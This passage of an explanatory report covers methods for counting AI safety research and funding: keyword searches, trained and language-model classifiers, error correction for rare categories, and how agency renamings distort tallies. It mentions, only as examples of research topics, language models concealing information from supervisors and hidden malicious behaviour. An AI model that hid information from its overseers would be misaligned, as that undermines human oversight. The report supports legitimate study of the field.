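Requiring each award to also mention AI removes most of the awards about gene sequences and lenses, but not projects that use AI to make something else safer. For example, a project that uses machine learning to predict falls in hospitals would probably mention patient safety, but it is an application of AI. Excluding every abstract that contains "patient safety" also removes a project on whether medical chatbots give dangerous advice, which meets the broad definition.

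A search also misses safety work that uses none of the chosen words. An abstract about whether a language model conceals information from the people supervising it could contain none of the four terms in the table, even though the project would be a central example of safety research under the narrow definition.

Keyword lists go out of date, too. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the terms most associated with AI research in 2022 differ from those of 2012. An analyst who searches 15 years of awards with today's safety vocabulary will miss more of the old awards than the new ones, so funding will seem to have grown faster than it did.

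### How the OECD found AI awards

To find AI awards of all kinds, the OECD counts an award as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term, such as "machine learning", or at least two non-core terms. It requires two because non-core terms have more than one meaning. "Neural network", for example, can also mean a network of brain cells. This ambiguity matters in NIH records because NIH funds a great deal of brain research.

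To build the list, the OECD team started with two existing lists of AI terms, one of them from NIH's subject headings. They then searched AI journals for words that resembled these terms, using software that turns each word into a string of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. They dropped the words that were too ambiguous, then repeated the process with the funding agencies' project descriptions, which added the vocabulary that applicants use.

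The OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* presents its method as a proof of concept, using data from eight countries and the EU. NIH and NSF accounted for over three quarters of the AI funding it identified. According to ITIF, a technology policy think tank, the two agencies' combined AI funding grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019. NSF spent 10 to 15 percent of its research funding on AI that year.

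These figures define AI broadly and include projects that use existing AI tools to contribute something new to another field. The OECD team also sorted the projects into five themes, such as general techniques and medical applications, but safety is not one of them.

The same rule would probably work less well for safety. Suppose "reward hacking" (getting a high score in training without doing the intended task) is a core term, and "safety", "robust", "alignment" and "control" are non-core. The hospital project would pass with two non-core terms if its description mentioned a robust evaluation and better patient safety. Ambiguous safety words are common throughout science, so this kind of accidental match is more likely than a study of brain cells containing a second ambiguous AI term.

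When an agency's records are confidential, the OECD can send the agency its search software, and the agency runs the search itself and returns only the results. This would be very useful for finding safety research, because agencies could search full applications for safety aims that the public abstracts leave out.

Even a careful keyword count is hard to compare with other counts. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) looked at several estimates built up from individual projects, including the OECD's, and concluded that their definitions, methods and data differed too much for easy comparison.

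### Searching Chinese awards

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, and it appears in the terms for food safety, road safety, cyber security and national security. The phrase 人工智能安全 can therefore mean preventing harm from AI systems or protecting those systems from attackers.

An analyst therefore can't use this word alone to apply a rule like NSF's, which accepted research on accidental failures and excluded research on attacks. The problem is smaller under the broad definition, which includes protecting AI systems from attack, but the search will still return projects that use AI to protect ordinary computer networks. For a narrow count, the analyst has to add more specific terms, such as 失控 (loss of control), and read the abstracts.

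Translating the abstracts first doesn't solve this. A translator, human or machine, has to choose "safety" or "security" each time, and an English search for "safety" will miss every award where the translator chose "security".

Chinese can also have several terms where English usually has one. The keyword list that Schoeberl and colleagues used for AI research in general has four Chinese terms for face recognition, but only 35 Chinese terms in total, compared with 104 in English. They did not test how well the Chinese search worked, and they advise reviewing its results carefully by hand. An analyst who uses a tested method for American awards and an untested one for Chinese awards can't tell how much of the difference between the two countries comes from the methods.

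### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised classifier is software that learns a category from examples that people have labelled. The analyst gives it abstracts marked "safety" or "not safety", and it adjusts its internal settings until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. The analyst then chooses a cutoff score and tests the classifier on labelled abstracts it has not seen. Because the classifier uses the whole text, an award can get a high score without containing any particular word.

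The labels used to train a classifier can come from researchers themselves. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on researchers' own assessments of how their work related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then applied it to the OECD's collection of award descriptions. A funder could likewise ask AI researchers whether their projects concern safety, although applicants may say yes too readily because they want the money.

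The choice of counterexamples matters as much as the labels. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. The classifier easily rejected papers on quantum physics but had more trouble with the cited papers, which were on related topics. Given one alignment paper and one cited paper, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Its results would have been much better in a test against random science papers.

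Kirchner and colleagues counted a new paper as alignment research if it scored above 75 percent. They chose that cutoff partly by looking at individual papers. A lower cutoff would have included more alignment papers but also more unrelated ones, so their estimate of the field's size depended partly on this choice.

CSET's comparison of four methods shows how much a good classifier can improve on keywords. Schoeberl and colleagues used each method to find AI papers:

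- **Keywords:** the search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms.
- **Fields of study:** software that compares a paper's text with text about each scientific field, taken from Wikipedia and the academic sources it cites.
- **Citation clusters:** groups of papers linked by citations, which count as AI in full if most of the papers in them are about AI.
- **Classifier:** a language model trained on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work and label it by subject, with volunteer editors checking the labels.

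The methods were tested on the arXiv papers and on papers from 13 leading AI conferences. A perfect method would have found all of these papers.

| Method | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv | F1, arXiv | Recall, conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 69% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 71% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier | 89% | 87% | 88% | 81% |

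The classifier had an advantage in both tests because it had learned from arXiv's labels and its training data included many of the conference papers. Still, the keyword list missed half the conference papers, even though specialists had built it over two years for a much larger and better-defined subject than AI safety. A simple keyword search for safety awards may also miss many of them.

Two methods can also produce similar totals while selecting very different papers. In a collection of about 72 million publications, the keyword search found 2.5 million AI papers and the classifier found 2.7 million, but the classifier selected only 55 percent of the papers the keyword search found. The four methods together selected about 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. Checking a new safety tally only by comparing its total with an older one would miss this kind of disagreement.

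These results don't transfer directly to awards. A grant abstract describes planned work, while a paper's abstract describes finished work. Citation clusters can't classify a new award because nobody has cited it yet. Keywords may do worse on a general science funder's awards than on arXiv papers. For example, "active learning" is one of CSET's AI terms, but it is also a style of classroom teaching, and NSF funds education research.

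### The Observatory's safety classifier

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory has a classifier for AI safety papers. Its 2023 definition covers research focused on making AI systems do what their makers or users intend, with minimal harmful side effects, under real-world conditions.

In practice, this is close to the broad definition. ETO includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and the monitoring of AI systems. It excludes most privacy-preserving learning, general improvements in accuracy, and the use of AI to solve safety problems that exist without AI, such as crime. A paper counts only if its main subject qualifies, so a short assessment of impacts at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough.

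CSET staff applied this definition to research articles by hand. They then used weak labelling, in which simple rules do much of the work of labelling examples:

1. They divided the articles, along with others that nobody had labelled, into three sets, for development, training and validation.
2. They wrote rules that predict whether an article concerns AI safety, based on keywords or on other clues such as the year of publication. A commercial software platform suggested some of the rules.
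3. They tested each rule on the development set and kept those with a precision of at least 74 percent.
4. They used these rules together to label the whole training set. Some of the labels would be wrong, which is why they are called weak.
5. They trained a classifier on the weak labels and tested it on the validation set.
6. They ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in their collection.

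Weak labelling saves a lot of reading, and a classifier trained on many imperfect labels can do better than any single rule. But the 74 percent is the minimum precision for each rule, not the accuracy of the finished classifier, and it doesn't measure how many relevant articles a rule misses. A rule that tagged only articles with "AI safety" in the title might easily meet the minimum and still miss most of the field.

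ETO's explanation of the definition gives no precision or recall for the finished classifier. ETO acknowledges in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the classifier sometimes wrongly tags articles as safety. Correcting ETO's totals for such errors requires both precision and recall, not only the 74 percent.

According to ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex dataset, the safety classifier considers only articles that an earlier classifier has identified as AI research. If the AI step found 87 percent of relevant articles and the safety step found 90 percent of those, overall recall would be about 78 percent. The articles lost in the first step may well include safety work. Schoeberl and colleagues listed five conference papers that their AI classifier had missed, including one about releasing data without compromising privacy and another about correcting for selection bias.

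With this method, ETO estimated that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. The annual number grew by 312 percent over the period. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, which was also 2 percent. The share barely changed because AI research as a whole was growing too.

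ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the website that presents these figures, describes them as estimates. They cover only articles with an English title or abstract and leave out secret and unpublished work. Secret AI safety research funded by an award would therefore be missing from the data.

In 2026, the Observatory updated the Almanac's data to cover 2019–2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new share for AI safety, so the latest figure in these announcements is still 2 percent, for 2018–2023. The update also added a topic page for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems. ETO's definition of AI safety includes that subject, so adding the two totals would count some articles twice.

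### Asking a language model

An analyst can also give a language model the definition and an abstract, and ask whether the abstract fits. This requires no training examples, though the analyst still needs some labelled abstracts to check the answers. The analyst can also easily change the definition, and so classify the same awards under both the narrow and the broad one.

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, used this approach for two subjects, large language model development and computer chip design and manufacture. They asked the model to summarise each paper in one sentence, then to classify the summary. They hand-labelled a small set of papers while writing the instructions, and a larger random sample to test the results.

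Precision was 88 percent for papers on language models and 86 percent for papers on chips. Recall was 100 percent for language models but 73 percent for chips, where the method missed more than a quarter of the relevant test papers. Good results on one subject are therefore weak evidence that the method will work for AI safety, whose boundaries are less clear than those of chip design.

Researchers have used a language model to identify government awards that involve AI. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the title, abstract and subject terms of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025. They told it to accept only projects in which AI played a substantive part, whether the researchers were developing AI methods or applying them. The model accepted 9,363 projects (15.9 percent)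 and then sorted them into fixed categories based on, for example, what the researchers used AI for and what kind of data they had.

They rejected simple keyword matching because medical abstracts often mix AI terms with ordinary statistical terms. The same two-step design would suit a count of AI safety awards. The first step would find the AI awards, and the second would record the kind of system, the technique and the type of harm, so that readers could apply their own definition of AI safety. As with ETO's classifier, the second step could not recover awards that the first step missed.

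However, a language model can be consistently wrong, and running it again may only repeat the mistake. If the instructions don't specify whether defences against tampered images count as AI safety research, the model may classify them the same way thousands of times. A newer model may classify them differently, so analysts should publish the exact instructions and the model's name, and reclassify awards from all years when they change either.

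### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026, a team applied this method to papers instead of awards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It classified 2,328 of them (4.2 percent) as AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety share | Safety papers out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
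| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The model used only titles and abstracts. It placed each paper in one of four classes: safety of advanced AI and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine papers were about AI control, meaning ways to keep a system from causing harm even if it is trying to.

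The team acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. It published its rubric and the model's explanation for each decision. Workshop papers, preprints and blog posts are missing, although much safety work appears in those forms. The team also considered scoring papers by relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that people could disagree.

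A steady rate of false positives can't explain most of the growth. Even if all nine papers tagged as safety in 2019 were mistakes, the error rate would be only about 0.3 percent of that year's papers, and the same rate would account for about 40 of the 999 tagged in 2026. But the error rate may have risen, because many more papers now deal with training chatbots on human preferences, which authors often call alignment whether or not safety is their aim.

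### Why 2 percent and 4.2 percent don't conflict

ETO's estimate of 2 percent covers 2018 to 2023, while most of the safety papers behind the conference figure of 4.2 percent date from 2025 and 2026. For 2019 to 2023, when the two periods overlap, the conference share was just under 1 percent (215 of 22,661 papers), less than half of ETO's figure. The two figures therefore don't show that safety's share of AI research doubled.

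The two sources also define safety differently. ETO counts research on bias and explainability as safety, but the conference team put most of it in other classes. ETO's total for AI research also includes journal articles from medicine, engineering and other fields that use AI, while the conference total includes only papers accepted at three selective conferences. No simple adjustment can convert one share into the other.

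Neither figure measures the share of money that goes to safety. An award can produce 20 papers or none, and a mathematician's paper usually costs far less than one that needs thousands of processor-hours. Suppose a government gives $1 million each to a safety team that publishes two papers and a capability team that publishes eight. The safety team gets half the money but publishes a fifth of the papers.

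Many papers also have private funding or come from companies. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the conference safety papers, and 120 of the papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy. Papers also appear long after the funding decision, so a rise in papers in 2026 may reflect awards governments made several years earlier.

A category's share of awards can differ from its share of money. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that AI projects at NIH received 13.4 percent more funding than other projects. If the average awards differed by that much, the 15.9 percent of projects that involved AI received about 17.7 percent of the money.

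### When the subject is rare

Suppose a database has 10,000 awards and 2 percent of them, or 200, are for AI safety. A classifier finds 90 percent of these and wrongly tags 3 percent of the rest.

| | Tagged | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not safety | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The classifier tags 474 awards as AI safety, but only 180 of those tags are correct, a precision of 38 percent. This makes safety appear to account for 4.7 percent of awards when the true share is 2 percent. At $500,000 per award, the estimate of safety funding would be $237 million instead of $100 million.

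The errors add up because there are 49 other awards for every safety award. If half the awards were about safety, the same classifier's precision would be almost 97 percent. Precision measured on one collection therefore doesn't apply to another with a different share of safety work.

About 16 percent of the papers in the test set for CSET's AI classifier were about AI, and the classifier's precision was 89 percent, which implies that it wrongly tagged about 2 percent of the other papers. A safety classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 47 percent if safety research made up only 2 percent of the collection.

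An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the apparent share. Let s be the true share of safety awards, r the recall, f the share of other awards that the classifier wrongly tags, and a the apparent share. The tagged awards consist of the safety awards that the classifier finds and the other awards that it tags by mistake:

a = s × r + (1 − s) × f

Moving the terms with s to one side gives:

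s = (a − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or 0.02, which is the true 2 percent.

The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the analyst sees the same 4.7 percent but has measured f slightly wrongly, the answer changes a great deal:

| False-positive rate used | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% |
| 3% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | Below zero |

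Measuring f accurately requires reading many awards. If an analyst checked 300 awards that were not about safety and found nine that the classifier had wrongly tagged, the estimate of f would be 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The corrected share could then be anywhere between zero and about 4 percent. Reducing the margin to half a point would require checking about 4,500 awards.

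The correction also fails if the error rates come from a different kind of text. A classifier tested on computer science papers may make far more mistakes with a health agency's awards, where "safety" and "control" are common words. If the classifier tags other awards as often as safety awards, the formula is undefined because it divides by r − f, which is then zero. If the two rates are close, small errors in them can change the corrected estimate a lot.

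Uncorrected figures are also unreliable for measuring trends. If the true share doubled from 2 to 4 percent and the error rates stayed the same, the apparent share would rise only from 4.7 to 6.5 percent, an increase of 37 percent. If the error rates changed as researchers adopted new words, the apparent share could rise or fall even if the true share stayed the same.

For a subject as rare as AI safety, it is usually better to have people read the awards the classifier tags. In the example, reading all 474 would identify the 180 correct ones, apart from any disagreement between readers. The analyst would also read a random sample of 500 untagged awards. If none of them was about safety, the classifier had probably missed fewer than 60 in total, and the true share would be between 1.8 and 2.4 percent. Reading both sets would take about ten hours at the blogger's speed of 100 abstracts an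 hour.

Having people read the tagged awards also gives a better estimate of total funding. The formula corrects the number of awards but doesn't account for differences in size between the wrongly and correctly tagged ones. After the reading, the analyst can add up the actual amounts of the awards that qualify and needs to estimate only the value of the few that the classifier missed.

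## What happens when agencies rename programs?

Changing a program's name or description without a matching change in the work it funds, known as relabelling, can make AI safety spending appear to rise or fall. This mostly distorts tallies built from budget headings, program names or keywords. US officials listed a wide range of older programs under "safety" in 2024, then left the word out of their main description of federal AI research in 2026.

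### Four events that look alike

Suppose an agency awards $10 million a year under a budget heading called "AI safety." Every award mentions safety in its abstract and meets an analyst's definition of safety research. The table gives the new totals after each of four events, assuming the other three don't happen.

| Event | Under the heading | Found by searching for "safety" | Meeting the definition |
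|---|---|---|---|
| Congress adds $5 million for new alignment projects | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| The agency moves $5 million of older research on faulty sensors under the heading | $15 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| The agency moves $4 million of interpretability awards to a "security" heading | $6 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Applicants add a sentence about safety to $3 million of capability proposals | $10 million | $13 million | $10 million |

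Someone who sees only the heading can't tell whether new alignment projects or old sensor research raised the total, because either would raise it by half. If the sensor research did meet the definition, the analyst should have counted it from the start, and the last column would be $15 million both before and after the move.

These events can also hide real growth. If Congress adds the $5 million in the same year that the agency moves the $4 million away, the heading's total rises by only 10 percent, although funding for safety research has grown by half.

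Renaming a program doesn't usually change the abstracts of awards it has already made, so a search of abstracts is less affected by new names than a search of program headings, though it is more affected by how applicants write. If the total under a heading jumps while the total from abstracts stays flat, the agency has probably moved existing work under that heading.

### How the wording of US documents changed

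The White House tells agencies which aims to emphasise when they ask for money. In August 2023, it told them to seek funds for reducing AI threats to "safety and security", among other things, and to develop "trustworthy, powerful advanced AI systems", according to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023). An agency that already had a suitable program had good reason to describe it in those words.

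The research area definitions that NITRD gave agencies for fiscal year 2025 used similar language, but the National Science and Technology Council described the same areas differently in its May 2026 budget supplement.

| Research area | Definition for fiscal 2025 | Description in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | "Responsible research", including "ensuring safety and security" | "High-impact research", including "AI security and resilience" |
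| Cyber security and privacy | Security, resilience, trustworthiness and privacy | Security, resilience and privacy |
| New high-capability computing | Challenges include reliability, trust and transparency | Challenges include reliability and security |
| Large-scale data | "Large-scale and diverse data" | "Large-scale and complex data" |

The word "diverse" disappeared even from the description of data, where it had nothing to do with hiring. That looks more like a change of vocabulary than of research, but comparing the two texts can't establish a motive. The council does say that it reviews the research areas partly "to reflect changing Administration priorities".

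The new description is weak evidence that agencies moved any money, because NITRD kept "ensuring safety and security" in the definition that agencies used for the fiscal 2026 budget.

The AI part of the 2026 supplement doesn't contain the words "safety," "trustworthy" or "responsible." Elsewhere in the document, "safety" appears in the names of agencies, such as the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, in the description of networked machines, and in the robotics section, where the council always writes "physical safety." Searching the supplement for "safety" therefore returns robots and medical devices but misses research on language models.

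Yet the AI part includes interpretability, controllability and steerability. For an analyst who defines AI safety narrowly, these terms are arguably more useful than "safety", which could cover almost any work on preventing accidents.

### Older programs under a safety heading

The same search has the opposite problem in documents from 2024. That July, the National Science and Technology Council published a progress report with "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" in its title and a chapter on safety and security. The chapter covers a DARPA tool that detects faked videos from signs such as lips slightly out of sync, NASA's work on verifying aviation software, and a system tested by DARPA that warns pilots about objects on the runway.

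Some of this meets the broad definition of AI safety, but not all of it was new. In 2018, NSF was already making many awards through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, its general cybersecurity program. The council still included the program in its "comprehensive response" to the 2023 national AI strategy. It also pointed to "noteworthy continuity" with earlier administrations, so a careful reader could tell that some of the work was older. An analyst who attributed the combined budgets of every program in the chapter to the 2023 strategy would be including funding that predated it.

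In November 2024, the National Science and Technology Council listed 17 programs and activities under the heading "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". Only three of the 17 entries contain the word "safety" in their title or description. Others include:

- An Army project to develop ways of assuring an autonomous Apache helicopter.
- A DARPA program to transfer what a machine learns in simple models to the real world quickly enough for "same-day autonomy".
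- NASA's work on protecting aviation systems from false GPS signals and other attacks.
- An NIH committee that gives advice on research involving emerging biotechnologies.

The DARPA program sounds closer to capability research, and the NIH committee may not do research. The list also seems to contain a copying error. An Air Force project on positioning and navigation has the same description as the Army's helicopter project, so an analyst who relied on descriptions might count the helicopter project twice. A program for sharing private data appears under safety, datasets and computer networks.

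Safety work also appeared under other headings. In July, the council listed DARPA's program against deception of AI systems under shared datasets, although DARPA had introduced it as a response to a safety challenge. The council listed the US AI Safety Institute under safety in July and under ethics in November. The institute kept its name and remained part of NIST throughout, so a count based on the council's headings would have shown a loss of safety work that didn't happen.

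Officials had to fit hundreds of programs under a few headings, and many belonged under several, so none of this proves that they wanted to inflate or hide safety spending.

### The UK institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change" (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Ten days later, he told MPs that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change met public expectations of such an organisation (Kyle, 2025).

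The renamed institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Ministers also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said his department was addressing those subjects through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination.

The institute's remit still included loss of control. In his statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and called the institute critical to understanding such risks. He gave no budget in the announcement, the statement or the letter, so these documents don't show whether spending rose or fell.

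How a renaming affects a tally depends on the tally's definition of safety. An analyst using the narrow definition would usually leave out research on fraud and abuse images. One using the broad definition would count it and would also need to include the department's work on bias, which could seem to have vanished if the analyst looked only at the institute.

Critics took the change more seriously than Kyle did. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. The UK government described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of advanced AI, and the UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

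The institute's later funding is better evidence than either description. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, it launched the Alignment Project. A search for organisations with "safety" in their names would therefore have missed a large new source of funding for research central to the narrow definition. The project doesn't show whether the institute's defence work has grown as well.

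### The US institute's new name and tasks

The US rewrote its institute's tasks more extensively. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would stay within NIST and continue to develop guidance and test AI systems, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

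In its list of tasks, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the Center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Research on these can meet the narrow definition. The list doesn't mention loss of control, but it does include looking for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' AI systems, which could require similar methods.

The Center will also assess international AI competition and the adoption of foreign AI systems. It will represent American interests against what the department considers unnecessary foreign regulation. This last task is diplomacy, so the staff time spent on it shouldn't count as safety research.

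The stated aims of NIST's work also changed. In July 2024, the National Science and Technology Council reported that more than 200 organisations working with the institute would help to "measure and improve AI safety and trustworthiness". In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce wanted guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems". An evaluation of whether a model helps people make weapons could fit either description, but research on fairness fits only the earlier one.

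Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both to uphold security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators.

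At least one of the safety institute's activities continued after June 2025. The institute had set up a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, with members from six departments and agencies. By May 2026, the taskforce had expanded to more than 10 agencies, according to a note added to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The membership count doesn't show how much money the taskforce receives or how much of its work is research.

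### Good reasons for a new name

An agency may rename a program because the old name misled people. If the UK institute had always concentrated on serious threats, as Kyle said, "security" may have described its work more clearly to the public. The name is still imperfect, since a model that escapes human control without anyone attacking it isn't an ordinary security problem.

A real change of mission is another good reason to rename a program. The US Center has tasks that few people would expect of a safety institute, such as assessing international competition. Keeping the old name could have led analysts to count that work as safety research.

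Technical vocabulary also changes, and a name chosen for a program's earlier work might discourage suitable applicants.

A new name can eventually change the research even if nothing changes at first. Names influence who applies for jobs and grants, which departments offer to cooperate, and how managers justify their choices. An analyst should therefore check the awards again a few years after the renaming.

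### How applicants follow the wording

Suppose a team wants to find the parts of a neural network that produce deceptive answers. It could have proposed this work in 2023 as a way to make AI "safe and trustworthy", and could propose the same experiments in 2026 as a way to make AI "secure and controllable". A keyword search using only the older terms would miss the 2026 proposal, so the safety research would appear to have ended.

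The National Science and Technology Council offers indirect evidence that proposals follow official priorities. It says actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed the requested amounts because "more proposals are submitted and funded" that support those priorities. Some applicants may have changed their research and others only their descriptions, but the council doesn't estimate how many did either.

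Rewriting a proposal can change the research itself, since an applicant who adds a safety test to please reviewers may have to carry it out. NSF required test plans for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which also made it harder to qualify with just a sentence about possible benefits.

### Evidence from climate aid and nanotechnology

Other fields provide better evidence of how a favoured label can affect spending figures. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa compared the Rio markers that donors gave their aid projects with the projects' descriptions. They found widespread misreporting of aid for reducing emissions. They also found signs that domestic politics influenced the misreporting, so carelessness was probably not the whole explanation.

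Climate aid is only partly comparable to AI safety funding. Rich countries had promised to help poorer ones deal with climate change, which gave donors a reason to report large totals. Governments have made no similar promise to spend a set amount on AI safety. In the United States, officials also have less reason to use the word "safety" now than they had in 2023, so undercounting has become a greater risk there.

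Nanotechnology is a closer match because the US government reported spending on research into its risks. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 119 projects that agencies had reported as mainly about the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology in fiscal year 2006. It found that 22 of them, accounting for about 18 percent of the reported money, were not mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards, much as a project might use AI to make roads safer without studying the safety of AI.

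The GAO attributed the errors to the reporting categories and a lack of guidance on how to divide projects with several aims. It also found relevant research that agencies hadn't reported under the risk heading, so the total contained errors in both directions. The auditors could identify these mistakes because they had a list of projects. Without a similar list for AI safety, nobody can say whether 18 percent would be a high or low error rate, and it would be wrong to simply subtract that share from a government's AI safety figure.

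### Testing whether the money is new

The analyst should start with the agency's budget from before the announcement. If the agency announces a safety program of $20 million a year just as its $15 million program on the same subjects expires, funding has grown by only $5 million a year. Where possible, the analyst should use actual spending for both years, not budget requests.

The timing of a budget also matters, because a request made before a program is renamed can't show how the renaming affected its funding. NIST's AI research funding was about $47 million in 2025, and the president requested almost the same amount for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council. He sent that request to Congress on 2 May 2025, a month before the safety institute was renamed. The figures also cover all of NIST's AI research, so they don't show what happened to the institute's own budget.

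An analyst can check whether researchers in a renamed program are doing different work by comparing award texts from before and after the change, concentrating on the experiments, the kind of AI system and the measures of success. A new sentence about safe automation doesn't make a robotics project safety research if the team still measures how quickly its robot completes a task. But if the team now measures whether the robot obeys a command to stop, part of the award may qualify.

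A new program is probably a continuation of an old one if most of its funding goes to teams that the agency already supported and their new abstracts closely resemble their old ones. Having the same recipients isn't enough to prove this, because AI safety is a small field and a program with entirely new projects may still fund many of the same researchers.

The most informative check is to classify awards from every year under the same rules, which produces a constant-definition series. Suppose the total under an agency's safety heading rises from $10 million to $18 million. The analyst reads all the agency's AI awards, including those under other headings, and finds that $12 million met the definition in the earlier year and $14 million in the later one. Funding for safety research grew by $2 million, and the other $6 million of the apparent increase came from changes in what the agency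 puts under the heading.

A funding series also needs to cover the same kinds of work every year. In its 2024 progress report, the National Science and Technology Council described "unprecedented growth" in federal AI research from 2018 to 2024. The report's chart includes AI-related work from other research areas, but no figure for such work was available for 2018. According to NITRD, this work added about $1.2 billion to the $1.9 billion reported in the AI area in fiscal year 2023. Including it for the first time that year would have raised the total by 63 percent, even if agencies had funded no new research.

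These checks are harder to apply to an institute that does its own research, since it may not publicly describe its internal projects. An analyst can compare its papers, test reports and job advertisements from before and after a renaming, but staff time would be better evidence. For the UK institute, the most useful figures would be the hours its researchers spent on misuse, loss of control and bias in 2024 and 2026, classified by the same rules for both years.

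## Why do published estimates differ so much?

Published estimates of AI safety funding range from about $9 million for 2017 to as much as $400 million, mainly because they cover different years, funders and kinds of work. The most detailed estimates cover mostly private donations, so they reveal little about government spending. For government research, the rule for choosing which awards to count can affect the total more than anything else. Five defensible rules, applied to one American agency, produce totals from $7.5 million to $144 million a year.

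### The main estimates

The fullest public count is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post from July 2023 that he updated in January 2025 with data for 2024. It lists three earlier estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put total spending at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, estimated that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

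The 2017 total left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons", according to a footnote quoted in Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). This excluded much of the university research that governments pay for.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an undated web page, gives a higher and less transparent figure of $250 million to $400 million for global safety research, with "medium confidence".

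| Estimate | Year | Scope | Funders | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism (history) | 2017 | Narrow | All that it could identify | Sum of known spending | About $9 million |
| 80,000 Hours (history) | 2019 | Narrow | Effective altruism funders | Open Philanthropy's grant database | About $40 million |
| Toby Ord (history) | 2020 | Reducing risk from AI | Not broken down | Author's estimate | $10–50 million |
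| A reader of McAleese's post | 2024 | Mainly narrow | Donors, companies, US and UK governments | Projections and announcements | $189 million |
| McAleese | 2024 | Narrow | Mainly foundations, plus NSF | Grant records and announcements | $111.2 million |
| EA Crux Project | Undated | "Global safety research" | Several, including companies | Estimate with some entries unknown | $250–400 million |
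| Federation of American Scientists | 2018–22 | Broad | One NSF directorate | Sorting a sample by hand | 10–15% of its AI funding |

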